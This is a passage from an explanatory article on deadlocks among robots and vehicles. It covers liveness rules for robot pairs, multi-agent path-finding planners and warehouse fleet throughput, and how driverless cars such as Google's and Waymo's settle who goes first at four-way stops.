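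The robots then switch to the nearest pair of speeds that satisfies the rule. If they are travelling at 1.0 and 0.9 m/s, the nearest pair is 1.16 and 0.58 m/s, so the faster one speeds up a little and the slower one brakes. Neither changes direction, and neither needs to send a message, because both can do the same calculation. If their speeds are exactly equal, two pairs are equally near, and identical deterministic programs cannot break the tie by themselves. The robots use a central auction only in this case, and the highest bidder goes first.

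### How well it works

Chandra and colleagues first tested the rule itself by sending two small robot cars through a doorway at five combinations of speeds. The cars succeeded at the three combinations that satisfied the rule and failed at the two that broke it. A wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot gave similar results in a doorway about half a metre wide.

In simulations of two robots in a doorway, a crossing and a hallway, three methods with no means of resolving deadlocks got stuck every time in all three scenes. These included a version of ORCA for wheeled robots and MPC-CBF, which plans a short distance ahead and applies a barrier function. The new controller had no deadlocks or collisions. Several older methods also avoided deadlock, but less smoothly. In the doorway, robots that escaped by random nudges strayed 1.87 m from their preferred paths, compared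 with 0.09 m under the new controller.

Gouru, Lakkoju and Chandra (2024) replaced the fixed ratio with a neural network in *LIVENET*. Their liveness condition requires whichever robot is on course to reach the crossing point first to stay first, and the network learns from example runs how strictly to apply it. They simulated two robots, 50 times in a doorway and 50 times at a crossing, and compared LiveNet with five other methods. LiveNet and the earlier controller by Chandra and colleagues succeeded in every run. MPC-CBF deadlocked every time, and the other three methods, all learning-based, collided every time.

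Those 50 runs hardly differed from one another, so they amount to little more than one result per scene. In a more informative second test, Gouru and colleagues varied the robots' starting positions, headings, speeds and goals to make 28 versions of the doorway, without changing either controller's settings. LiveNet solved 25 of them and the earlier controller solved 16. The earlier controller's rule has a sound derivation, but it still failed in 12 of the 28 doorways without retuning. The researchers also hand-tuned the controller that produced LiveNet's examples for each scene.

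*LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) combines the two-to-one rule with the kind of raw distance measurements a lidar or depth camera produces, so the robots do not need exact positions for every obstacle. Two simulated quadrotors succeeded in all 50 runs in a doorway and all 50 at a crossing, while the five comparison methods failed every run. Those failures were collisions in nine of the ten combinations of method and setting, and deadlocks in only one. LIVEPOINT's own controller also crashed in every run without its liveness rule, although its safety constraint should have stopped the robots. The perfect score is therefore stronger evidence that the controller prevents crashes in this simulator than that it prevents deadlocks.

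MPC-CBF appears in all three studies, and its results show how much the type of failure depends on the set-up.

| Simulated test with two robots | Result for MPC-CBF | Result for the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues: doorway, crossing, hallway | Always deadlocked | No deadlocks or collisions |
| Gouru and colleagues: doorway, crossing | Always deadlocked | Always succeeded |
| Chen and Chandra: doorway | Always collided | Always succeeded |
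| Chen and Chandra: crossing | Always deadlocked | Always succeeded |

Rohan Chandra is an author of all three papers, and each comparison involves only two robots. For three robots at a doorway, Chandra and colleagues found workable speed ratios by experiment rather than deriving them.

### Settling the order after a stall

Another approach lets the deadlock form and then imposes an order. The simplest version is a right-hand rule, which makes all the stuck robots shift clockwise around each other. Chandra and colleagues say such rules work better than random nudges, but that they push robots off their preferred paths and that many of them cannot handle more than three robots.

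Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, detect stalled robot arms by measuring how much the forces guiding them cancel out. The arms move as if springs pulled them towards their goals and pushed them away from each other. Each arm adds up the strengths of these forces, subtracts the net force, and counts as stalled if the difference exceeds 4 newtons. For example, a pull of 20 newtons against an opposing push of 20 gives a total of 40 and a net force of zero, so the difference is 40 newtons.

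The stalled arms then negotiate. An arm gets priority if it is gripping or releasing a block close to another robot, or if it is within 6 cm of its target. Otherwise the arms draw lots, and each arm's chance of winning is proportional to exp(−αc), where c is the number of times it has already won and α sets how much past wins reduce its chance. With α = 1, an arm with two fewer wins than its only rival has an 88% chance. The winner moves toward its goal, avoiding people but ignoring the other arms, which only keep out of its way.

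In one test, two real arms had to carry blocks along crossing paths. Without negotiation they stalled after about 25 seconds and had still not finished at 150 seconds, but with negotiation they completed the task. Zhang and colleagues saw no unresolved deadlocks in any of their trials, which involved up to two real arms working with two people and up to four simulated arms. They also say the method cuts the probability of getting stuck from as much as 61.2% to zero. The first figure is the calculated chance that the straight paths of three robots cross, assuming that every crossing causes a deadlock, and not a measured rate. They do not prove that the method always works, and they say there may be rare exceptions.

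In another of their trials, one arm tried to hold its position over the middle of the table while its neighbour placed blocks. Only the first arm avoided the other, and they never deadlocked, even without negotiation. The head-on case is different because both robots must keep their distance, so giving one a stronger pull towards its goal does not help.

Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Models to the Rescue*, use a large language model as a central arbiter for robots that communicate with one another. The model picks one robot as leader and gives it points to drive through. Gouru and colleagues group this method with right-hand rules, reservations and auctions, and object that all of them disturb the robots' paths more than necessary and often work poorly when other robots are unpredictable and may not cooperate. A coin toss would break the tie just as well, but a language model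 could be more useful where the robots need a route around an obstacle and not just an order of passing. It still depends on every robot being connected and following instructions.

### What each robot assumes about the others

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person will walk, and its uncertainty grows the further ahead it looks. Suppose two people are walking side by side down a corridor 3 m wide, 1 m and 2 m from the left wall. If the robot can predict their sideways positions four seconds ahead only to within a metre, their possible positions cover the whole width. Every path forward looks unsafe, so the robot stops.

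Better prediction does not solve this problem, because people walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap even when the robot knows exactly where each of them is heading. Trautman and Krause argued that the mistake is to predict people's movements as if the robot were not there, since people make room for someone walking towards them. Chandra and colleagues saw a mild case of the problem when they tested a standard planner against a person at a corridor crossing. The robot stopped in front of the person and moved only when the person stepped back. With their own controller, which uses the person's speed as a cue, the robot sped up when the person slowed down.

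Reciprocal methods avoid freezing by assuming that the other robot will do its share of the avoidance, and their guarantees fail if it doesn't. In the head-on example, suppose that the oncoming robot ignores the rule and holds a steady 2 m/s. The first robot still does only its half, so at a gap of 3 m it may still be driving forwards at 0.67 m/s. It starts to reverse only once the gap is below the safety distance, and at 0.8 m the constraint requires it to reverse at just 0.11 m/s. If it had taken full responsibility for avoiding the collision, it would have been reversing at 0.67 m/s when the gap was still 3 m, and it would have kept reversing for as long as the other robot kept coming.

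The head-on proofs also assume that robots can change velocity instantly. In *Methods for Collision–Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments*, Hoy (2018) notes that this assumption is physically unrealistic, though it simplifies collision avoidance because a robot can halt whenever it needs to.

Robots do not need to exchange messages to meet the liveness conditions, but the two-to-one rule relies on both robots doing the same calculation from the same speeds. Chandra and colleagues do not expect this of people, so near a person their robot makes the whole adjustment, slowing to half the person's speed if it is the slower one and speeding up if it is the faster. Two robots using this version with each other could deadlock if noisy sensors led each to conclude that it was the slower one. Each would repeatedly drop to half the other's speed, so from 1 m/s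 they would fall to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125 m/s, and end up standing at the doorway. Chandra and colleagues leave errors in measuring a neighbour's speed to future work.

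## Warehouse fleets and planning paths for many robots

A central planner avoids the symmetry problem because it can send one robot first. Deadlocks still occur in large warehouses, both because the planner has to find routes for hundreds or thousands of robots before their next move is due and because real robots don't keep exactly to a timetable.

### The planning problem

Researchers call the task multi-agent path finding, or MAPF. The map is a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of places a robot can occupy, usually the squares of a grid, and E is the set of links between neighbouring places. Time advances in steps. Each robot has a start and a goal, and in each step it either waits or moves to a neighbouring place. If π_i(t) is the place of robot i at step t, a plan is valid if no two robots i and j ever

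- share a place, so that π_i(t) = π_j(t), or
- swap places, so that π_i(t+1) = π_j(t) and π_j(t+1) = π_i(t).

*Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the best plan as the one in which the robots take the fewest total steps, including waits, to reach their goals. In *lifelong* MAPF, a robot that reaches its goal immediately gets another, and the aim is to maximise throughput, the number of goals reached per step.

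These rules let a robot enter a square in the same step that another robot leaves it. The four cars in the crossroads would therefore not be deadlocked in MAPF, which assumes perfect timing, because they could all move into the next quarter of the crossroads at the same instant. Real drivers get stuck there because they wait until the space ahead is empty.

Finding the best plan is NP-hard (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*), so the time any known exact method needs can grow very quickly as robots are added. On a grid, each robot has up to five options per step (wait, or move in one of four directions), so n robots have up to 5ⁿ joint moves per step. For ten robots, that is nearly ten million.

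Deciding whether any plan exists is much easier. In 1984 Kornhauser, Miller and Spirakis gave a method for pieces that move one at a time into empty places, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the map. Yu and Rus later covered the case where a full ring of robots rotates together. Similarly, a quick check shows whether a scrambled sliding-tile puzzle has a solution, but finding the shortest solution is NP-hard for large boards.

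### One aisle, one passing bay

Take an aisle of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 and closed at both ends, with a single passing bay beside square 3. A red robot at square 1 has to get to square 5, and a blue robot at square 5 has to get to square 1. Alone, each would need four steps. Together they can do this:

| Step | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 (waits) |
| 3 | bay | 3 |
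| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |

Red needs six steps and Blue needs five, for a total of 11. No plan has a lower total, because one robot must go in and out of the bay and the other cannot pass square 3 before step 3.

A planner that plans for one robot at a time misses this. If it plans Red first, Red takes the shortest route and parks at square 5. Blue would have to be in square 3 at step 2 to reach the bay in time, but Red is there. Blue can then only back up ahead of Red to the end of the aisle, where Red is due to park, so the planner finds no route for Blue. The layout is symmetrical, so planning Blue first fails in the same way.

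### Three ways to plan

**Conflict-Based Search** (CBS) finds the best plan by adding restrictions only where robots clash:

1. Plan the shortest path for each robot as if it were alone.
2. Find a conflict, such as two robots in one square at the same step.
3. Make two copies of the plan. In one copy, ban Red from that square at that step. In the other, ban Blue.
4. In each copy, replan only the robot with the new ban.
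5. Pick the copy with the lowest total and return to step 2. Stop when the chosen copy has no conflict.

In the aisle, CBS starts with a total of 8 and a clash in square 3 at step 2. Banning Red from that square at that step makes Red wait for a step, which raises the total to 9 and leads to a new clash with Blue, this time head-on. CBS has to rule out all the ways of waiting that would give a total of 8, 9 or 10 before it accepts 11.

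The result is optimal because splitting never rules out a valid plan. In any valid plan, at least one of the two robots is absent from the disputed square at that step, so at least one copy still allows that plan. However, the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of conflicts. If no valid plan exists, the basic version never stops, which is one reason to run the easier existence test first.

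**Prioritised planning** puts the robots in an order and plans their paths one at a time, each around the paths already fixed. It is fast, but Zheng and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee the best plan, or any plan at all. Changing the order sometimes helps. No order works with the bay in the middle, but if the bay were beside square 4, planning Red first would work because Blue could reach the bay in time. Planning Blue first would still fail.

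**Priority Inheritance with Backtracking** (PIBT), which Okumura and colleagues published in 2019, plans a single step at a time:

1. Each robot's priority rises for every step it spends short of its goal and drops to the bottom when it arrives.
2. The robot with the highest priority reserves the neighbouring square closest to its goal.
3. If another robot is standing there, that robot inherits the high priority and has to choose its own next square at once, which may push a further robot.
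4. If a pushed robot has nowhere to go, the robot behind it tries its next-best square.
5. The remaining robots choose in order of priority.

PIBT guarantees that every robot will reach its goal at some point, provided that every pair of neighbouring squares lies on a loop of at least three squares. On such a map, the robot with the highest priority can always advance, because the robots in its way can at worst shift round the loop into the square it is leaving. It reaches its goal within d steps, where d is the longest of the shortest routes between any two squares. It then drops to the lowest priority and another robot takes its place, so n robots need at most n × d steps. Aisles open at both ends normally meet the condition, but dead ends don't.

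The five-square aisle shows what happens without loops. If Red has priority, it pushes Blue back to square 5 and then stops in square 4 because Blue has nowhere to go. Every later step repeats the same calculation with the same result, so the two are deadlocked, with the bay empty behind them.

A dead end can also produce livelock. Suppose an aisle runs from open floor at square 1 to a closed end at square 4. Red starts at square 1 and has to finish at 3, while Blue starts at 4 and has to finish at 2. Red pushes Blue back and reaches square 3, at which point its priority drops. Blue, now the higher of the two, pushes Red out to square 1 and reaches square 2. Then Blue's priority drops and Red pushes it back in. This goes on for ever, although the robots could easily change places on the open floor outside. (In lifelong MAPF this particular cycle would end, because each robot gets a new goal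 when it arrives.)

LaCAM, a 2023 method, searches over arrangements of the whole fleet, using PIBT to propose a move for all the robots at once. It can therefore abandon an arrangement that doesn't lead to a solution and try another. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (Arita and Okumura, 2026) describes this search as a way to avoid local deadlock and livelock.

### How many robots a floor can hold

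A warehouse with more robots completes more tasks, up to a point. In *Stress-Relief Annealing*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a floor of 33 by 36 squares with 240 shelves and 22 workstations, where 36 popular shelves each drew ten times as many visits as an ordinary one. They planned the robots' paths with RHCR, a leading lifelong method, which here replanned every five steps and removed conflicts in the next ten steps.

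Throughput peaked with 175 robots, when the median run completed 5.4 tasks per step, or one task per robot about every 32 steps. With 200 robots, eight of ten runs came almost to a standstill, ending below one task per step. With 250 or more, every run ended below 0.4.

The peak has a simple explanation. Let ℓ(v) be the share of trips whose route crosses square v. If the warehouse completes λ tasks per step, then λℓ(v) robots enter that square per step. A square can take only so many entries, say c, so throughput cannot exceed

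λ ≤ c / ℓ*

where ℓ* is the value of ℓ for the busiest square. Luo and colleagues measured c at 0.73 in their simulations, and ℓ* on the original floor was 0.139, which gives a ceiling of about 5.25. The observed 5.4 is slightly higher, probably because the estimate assumes that robots always take a shortest route, whereas real plans include detours round the busiest squares.

This explains why throughput stops rising but not why it collapses, which also depends on the planner. The next table gives average tasks per step with 300 robots on the original floor and on one where the researchers' program moved the shelves to reduce traffic on the busiest squares.

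| Planner | Original shelves | Rearranged shelves |
|---|---|---|
| RHCR | 0.13 | 9.81 |
| PIBT | 4.45 | 7.77 |

On the crowded original floor, PIBT levelled off while RHCR collapsed. Arita and Okumura saw how such a collapse develops when they ran RHCR with 1,000 robots on an open floor of 48 by 48 squares. When RHCR could not find a collision-free plan in time, it used a cruder method that made many robots wait, and the waiting robots made the next planning problem harder. PIBT's plans are worse than RHCR's on uncrowded floors, but it always produces a next move in time.

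PIBT has limits too. Luo and colleagues found that on a floor twice as long and twice as wide, with the original arrangement of shelves, it deadlocked with 1,200 or more robots. That need not contradict its guarantee, even if the map meets the loop condition, because the guarantee allows roughly 156,000 steps for 1,200 robots and a longest route of roughly 130 squares, while a test run lasts 1,000 steps.

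Rearranging the shelves lowered ℓ* to about 0.06 and roughly doubled the number of robots the smaller floor could sustain. Only one of 50 runs did badly with 300 robots, and twelve did with 350. The program took only 19 minutes on one processor core because it estimates traffic from the shortest routes instead of simulating the fleet. When set to minimise travel distance alone, it packed the popular shelves into a dense central band. This shortened each robot's trips, but all 100 test runs on those layouts deadlocked, half with 250 robots and half with 300.

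A planner can also spread the traffic over a fixed floor. In Arita and Okumura's method, the planner first sketches a short path for each robot, normally 20 steps long, that avoids the other robots' expected positions. PIBT then gives priority to moves that follow the sketch, and LaCAM searches up to ten steps ahead. The robots carry out only the first step before the planner replans from what is left of the old plan. With shorter look-aheads, the method planned each step for 10,000 simulated warehouse robots in under a second. Its throughput was about 30% higher than PIBT's, while RHCR could not keep up with 2,000 robots.

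It did less well in another large warehouse with long aisles one square wide, where a rival method that plans detours from a map of the whole floor worked particularly well. Arita and Okumura suspect this was because the aisles were longer than the planning window. A robot can enter such an aisle before an oncoming robot comes into its window, which is how head-on deadlocks start.

They count a run as failed, and stop it, once more than half of the robots are standing still. With 1,000 robots, a permanent jam of 400 would not by itself end the run, though it would lower throughput. For runs that do fail, the reported throughput covers only the time before the failure. The published averages are therefore much more informative about traffic flow than about how often small groups get stuck.

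### When a robot runs late

Robots can deadlock even with a valid plan if they follow it by the clock. In the plan for the five-square aisle, Red enters square 3 at step 2 and the bay at step 3, just as Blue moves into square 3. If Red starts one step late, it is only ready to leave square 2 at step 3, when Blue sets off for square 3 on schedule. If Blue gets there first, it blocks Red's way to the bay, and Red is still in square 2, which Blue needs next. Their sensors prevent a collision, but neither robot's plan includes backing up.

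Delays like this are routine, because most planners assume that robots move from square to square without taking time to turn. The robots that Yan and colleagues simulate have a top speed of 2 metres per second and take two seconds to make a quarter turn. In that time, a robot going straight at full speed covers four one-metre squares. A plan that ignores turning can therefore misjudge a robot's position by several squares after one corner.

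The remedy is to keep the plan's order but drop its timetable. Hönig and colleagues introduced the *action dependency graph* for this in 2019. It has a node for every planned move. Arrows link each robot's moves in sequence, and wherever two robots use the same square, another arrow shows that the later one must wait until the earlier one has left. The order for square 3 is Red, Blue, Red. If Red starts late, Blue stays in square 4 until Red is in the bay, and Red stays in the bay until Blue has left square 3, so the delay doesn't cause a deadlock.

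The arrows cannot form a loop like the one in a wait-for graph of deadlocked cars if the planner forbids robots from circling in a full ring, where each enters the square that the next one leaves. Each arrow runs from a move at one planned step to a move at the same step or a later one, so a loop would have to consist entirely of moves at the same step, which happens only in such a ring. Without loops, some move is always free to start, and every robot arrives as long as none stops for good.

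In lifelong operation, the system has to keep adding new plans while the robots are still driving. Yan and colleagues tested how best to do this in a physics-based simulator, on six maps and with up to 2,000 robots:

- **When to replan.** With few robots, planning one second ahead and replanning every second gave the best throughput. With many, it was better to plan further ahead and replan less often. Frequent replanning did not reliably bring plan and floor back into step, because the planner has to predict where each robot will be when the new plan takes effect, and the prediction is never exact.
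- **What to do if the planner runs out of time.** One method keeps the unfinished, colliding paths and inserts as few waits as possible to make them safe. Another discards them and uses PIBT. The added waits worked better among scattered obstacles with many robots. In rooms joined by narrow openings they caused congestion, and PIBT did better because it tends to keep robots moving.
- **How realistic the planner should be.** Planning for turns improved throughput whenever the planner finished in time, but it also reduced the number of robots the planner could handle.

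None of these choices was best everywhere, so results from the simplified board model may not carry over to a real warehouse.

### Prevention, avoidance and recovery

Warehouse engineers sort their methods by when each one deals with a deadlock. Müller illustrates this with two robots that approach three narrow aisles from opposite ends.

*Prevention* makes deadlock impossible by designing out one of the four conditions, for example by making every aisle one-way. *Avoidance* leaves the aisles two-way, but a control rule, such as a traffic light, lets a robot in only if nothing is coming the other way. The dependency graph is a form of avoidance because it controls the robots' moves, not the layout. *Detection with recovery* lets a deadlock happen, then detects it and makes one robot reverse or take another route. Operators can also ignore deadlocks and have maintenance staff restart stuck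 vehicles, which computer scientists call the ostrich algorithm. According to Müller, industry relies mostly on prevention.

Müller and colleagues compared deadlock prevention, avoidance and recovery by simulating eight-hour shifts with three to nine vehicles in six layouts. One-way aisles prevented deadlocks easily but performed worse than two-way aisles with avoidance or recovery. In one layout, throughput under prevention fell once the fleet grew beyond about five to seven vehicles. Vehicles often waited less with recovery than with avoidance, particularly in long aisles, but they had to resolve hundreds of deadlocks per shift. Each deadlock added an average detour of about 20 metres, so 300 of them would add about 6 km of driving.

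When the researchers gave the vehicles random faults, the comparison shifted in favour of avoidance, which had the best throughput across the different fault patterns. With rare, short faults, seven vehicles using avoidance moved 120 loads an hour, a rate that ten vehicles using prevention did not reach.

Müller also asked whether software that learns by trial and error can beat hand-written methods. Two learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, controlled four robots in three small warehouse layouts, with 100 random sets of starts and goals in each. Müller compared them with CBS and with a variant of the standard route-finding method A* that makes decisions as the robots move. A run counted as a success if the method found paths for all four robots within a minute.

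| Layout | A* variant | CBS | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of shelves | 100% | 83% | 96% | 90% |
| Blocks with dead ends | 23% | 33% | 100% | 88% |
| Fishbone pattern | 44% | 80% | 94% | 98% |

The learned controllers did far better among dead ends but were not needed on the simplest floor. This is weaker evidence for learning than it looks, because CBS eventually finds a plan whenever one exists, so it failed only because this implementation was too slow. Where CBS succeeded, its median plan was shorter than those of the learned controllers. The comparison also leaves out PIBT and LaCAM, and four robots are very few. In a separate factory simulation, going from two robots to four cut the average score by 18%. Many of the controllers trained there kept their robots still to avoid collisions, even though this lost them points.

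Combining a neural network with prioritised planning looks more promising for large fleets. Zheng and colleagues train a network to choose only the priority order. Prioritised planning then finds the paths, with a repair step for remaining conflicts. Learned orders gave on average 25% more throughput than random ones. Random ordering is a weak baseline, but the method also had the highest total throughput of all those compared. The network tended to give priority to robots in congested areas and steered others away to open a path for them.

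### Isolating a broken-down robot

A dependency graph works only if a late robot eventually moves. If the robot has broken down, every robot due to pass after it waits, and others queue behind them. European standards require driverless industrial trucks to have an emergency-stop function, and in practice a local fault can trigger a designed common-cause stop of the whole fleet.

*No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) proposes fencing off a small "dead zone" around a fault instead of stopping the whole fleet. In the basic version, robots whose routes avoid the zone carry on. Any robot already due to cross the zone drives in and stays there, and the planner routes new jobs around the zone. In simulations with 15 robots on a 50-by-50 grid, the fleet finished about 210 jobs in 1,000 steps, compared with about 50 after a full stop.

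That gap depends heavily on the set-up. The full stop began between steps 166 and 333 and lasted until the end of the run, so the fleet lost at least two-thirds of its working time. If staff had cleared the fault after 100 steps, the fleet would have missed only about a tenth of its jobs during a full stop. The basic version also sacrifices one or two robots each time, and its safety condition covers only robots outside the zone. If the zone is a single square, the rule sends every affected robot to that square.

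A more careful version sends robots anticlockwise round the zone. Ogorelysheva and colleagues prove that this causes no collisions if the robots always stay at least 2P + 1 squares apart, where P is the number of squares in the ring around the zone. For a zone of one square, P is 8 and the spacing is 17. Only about five of the 15 robots could then be active at once, and the fleet finished 74 jobs, roughly a third as many as in the basic version. When the researchers cut the spacing to P/2, or 4 squares, the fleet finished about 160 jobs. But with 25 robots at that spacing, 3% of runs included a collision.

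### Amazon's fleet

Real warehouses already operate at the scale of these simulations. Luo and colleagues cite a 2022 Amazon article that puts up to 4,000 robots in a single warehouse. In July 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and that its robots worked at more than 300 sites. That is an average of roughly 3,000 per site, although not all of them drive.

In the same announcement, Amazon introduced DeepFleet, an AI system for coordinating the robots' movements, and said it would cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes the underlying models. Amazon's researchers trained four designs on records of hundreds of thousands of robots and tested how well each predicted where robots would go next. The two most promising designs focused on interactions between nearby robots and updated each robot's state at its own time, without the shared clock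 of the MAPF model.

Good traffic predictions don't guarantee that a fleet is free of deadlock, because predicting traffic is different from planning it. The 10% figure also doesn't show how much DeepFleet helps with deadlocks. A robot's travel time includes any time it spends stuck, so the saving could come from fewer deadlocks, shorter queues or more direct routes.

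## How driverless cars decide who goes first at an intersection

Nobody plans the order in which cars cross a public intersection, as a warehouse planner can for robots. Where there are no working traffic lights, both human drivers and driverless cars have to work out the order from a few rules and from what the others do. The usual test case is the American all-way stop, where every car must stop at a line before taking its turn to cross.

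### What the rules settle

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains who goes first in a short information sheet. The first car to stop goes first. If two stop at the same time, the one on the right goes first. If two face each other and one is turning left, the one going straight goes first. A final instruction, "When in Doubt, Bail Out", overrides these rules and advises a driver who feels unsafe to let the others go.

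In Washington State, "first to arrive, first to go" comes from the driver guide rather than the law, according to Kitsap Daily News. The statute only requires a driver who has stopped to yield to vehicles that are in the intersection or dangerously close to it. The *2024 California Code* does include the yield-to-the-right rule for all-way stops, but its wording covers only two vehicles.

Austria's supreme court, the OGH (1977), held that once two cars have both stopped at a junction, neither has priority. The Austrian priority rule applies to moving vehicles, and no rule determines which of two stationary cars may start first. The drivers can settle the matter only by communicating with each other, and if neither does, both are equally at fault. A programmer therefore can't always look up the right answer, because in some cases the law leaves it to the drivers.

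### One car's decision

Autoware is open-source driving software, and Autoware Foundation's *Intersection*, the documentation for its junction module, shows what the calculation can look like. A car running it approaches a junction and goes through these steps:

1. It finds the vehicles in the lanes that cross its path. Tags on its map mark the lanes over which it has priority, and it leaves those out.
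2. It checks for a stationary vehicle on its path, inside the junction or just past the exit. If there is one, it waits outside, so that it won't be stranded in the middle.
3. It predicts when it will be in the junction and where the other vehicles will be, and adds a safety margin before and after. If it expects to cross between 2 and 6 seconds from now and the margins are 2 seconds each, no other vehicle's predicted path may overlap its own at any time in the next 8 seconds.
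4. If there is an overlap, it switches to "stop" immediately. It switches back to "go" only after the way has stayed clear for a set period.
5. Once it is too close to stop without braking hard, it no longer checks for conflicts and drives through. At 5 m/s and with a braking limit of 2.5 m/s², that point is 5 m before the first crossing lane.

If a parked van or a building hides part of a crossing lane, the car also creeps forward until it can see enough.

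This module ranks lanes rather than arrival times, so at an all-way stop a car must also record when each of the others stopped and compare those times with its own. If two cars stop a fraction of a second apart, their records may differ on which stopped first, just as the vehicles in the earlier narrow-road example differed on which was nearer.

Mutual waiting arises at the third step. Suppose two cars have stopped at right angles and both are due to go straight. Each predicts that the other will cross, finds that their paths overlap, and stays put. A car that is yielding looks the same as one that is about to start, so a stop doesn't show whether the car will go. Each car therefore keeps waiting for the other, forming a two-car loop in the wait-for graph.

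A time limit on waiting doesn't reliably end a standoff, because two similar cars may start together and stop again. If each car needs half a second to detect that the other has moved, one must start at least half a second before the other to avoid this. With a smaller lead, both are moving before either has noticed. Each failed attempt adds to the delay, because the cars stop immediately but must see a clear way for some time before they try again.

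Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, films driverless cars in American traffic. He says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that the cars stop at four-way intersections and take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they start at the same time as another car and stop again, which confuses human drivers. Brown gives no figures for how often this happens. An earlier study by Brown and two colleagues, summarised by the University of Copenhagen (2023), used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. Such videos are good for studying how an encounter goes wrong but not for estimating how often it does, since people may be more likely to post the awkward ones.

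### When the rule goes round in a circle

When four cars stop at the same moment, one on each arm of a crossroads and all going straight on, each must yield to the car on its right. In right-hand traffic, the southbound car yields to the eastbound car, the eastbound to the northbound, the northbound to the westbound, and the westbound to the southbound. If all four obey the rule, none can go. They are waiting in the same cycle as the four cars stuck inside a junction in the first section, except that here the junction is empty.

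Removing any one car breaks the loop. Without the westbound car, the northbound car has nobody on its right and goes first, followed by the eastbound car and then the southbound one. The cars also have no reason to wait if all four are turning right, because their paths never cross. A car that checks for crossing paths would then go, but one that applies the rule literally would still wait.

Exact four-way ties are rare. If four cars reach their lines at random moments within the same ten seconds, there is about a 0.4% chance that all four arrive within one second of each other. If arrivals within three seconds count as tied, the chance is about 8%. A cautious program that requires a clear lead before treating its car as first will therefore meet this loop far more often than one that accepts a smaller lead. "When in Doubt, Bail Out" works when one driver follows it, but if all four do, they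 all keep waiting.

Human drivers usually get out of such a loop quickly. According to *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, one or more of them will test whether they can go first, which often helps the group agree on an order. Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook* similarly tells drivers at a four-way stop to roll slowly forward to show that they intend to go. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, describes how drivers combine such movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests.

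The Autoware module also creeps forward, but only to see round obstacles, and it stops instantly if it detects a conflict while creeping. A human driver who rolls forward half a metre is signalling a wish to go first and watching how others respond. The software may misinterpret this signal. If it treats another driver's first small movement as the start of a crossing, it will stop even when that driver is only checking whether it will yield.

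### The car that kept waiting

In a 2009 test, a car from Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, couldn't get through a four-way stop (Richtel and Dougherty, 2015, *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem*, New York Times). The car was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage, according to the passage quoted in The Week's *Google's driverless cars follow all traffic rules perfectly*.

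The Google car got stuck because it followed "first to stop, first to go" literally while the human drivers hardly stopped, not because it was too polite, as people often retell it. In the terms of the first section, this was starvation rather than deadlock, because the human drivers weren't waiting for the car.

The company had already dealt with the problem by the time the story appeared. Brad Templeton, a former consultant to the project, told The Robot Report that the team programmed special behaviour for four-way stops quite early on. He explained that if a driver doesn't assert the right of way at most such junctions, others will take it, even if they arrived later. In the go-or-yield game, a car that always yields lets every opponent gain by going.

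Fortune (2015) reported that Google was making its cars drive more like people, for example by creeping forward at stop signs. Chris Urmson, who led the project, had called the cars "a little more cautious than they need to be". Human drivers had rear-ended the Google cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars braked or hesitated where a person wouldn't have.

### Waymo becomes more assertive

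Ten years later Waymo made a similar change across a working taxi service. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported in June that Waymo's cars had begun rolling forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. In December, Bindley's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) described cars that had once let everyone else go first at stop signs and now competed for their turn. At one four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo car set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting for its own turn.

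Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" and that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. Ludwick's main reason was that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. The rules of the road can also conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but shouldn't obstruct traffic either, so a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck has to break one of the rules. Waymo's cars now cross the line, as a human driver would. One regular passenger, who was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, told Bindley that the cars now get round such obstacles as well as an Uber driver does.

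Assertive driving leaves a smaller margin when the car misjudges somebody. Bindley spoke to a pedestrian who was startled when a Waymo car accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it, and to a police sergeant in San Bruno who had stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Waymo reports that its cars have had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. That is a strong safety record, but it doesn't show how the change affected safety, because it doesn't compare the assertive cars with the earlier, more deferential ones. It also excludes minor collisions and near misses, where the effect of a smaller margin would probably show first.

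Hannah Pelikan, who studies human–robot interaction at Linköping University, gives another reason for quicker decisions. She told Stockholm University that there is no "time-out mode" in traffic, and that a car that stops because it is uncertain can create new problems. If people make room for the car, it should accelerate promptly. This is narrower than being bold in general, because the car's move depends on what others have just done. It also suits mixed traffic better than a meeting between two driverless cars. Assertiveness works because somebody else gives way, but two driverless cars can both start and then both brake if they are equally assertive, or both wait if they are equally polite.

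### Searching for deadlocks in a simulator

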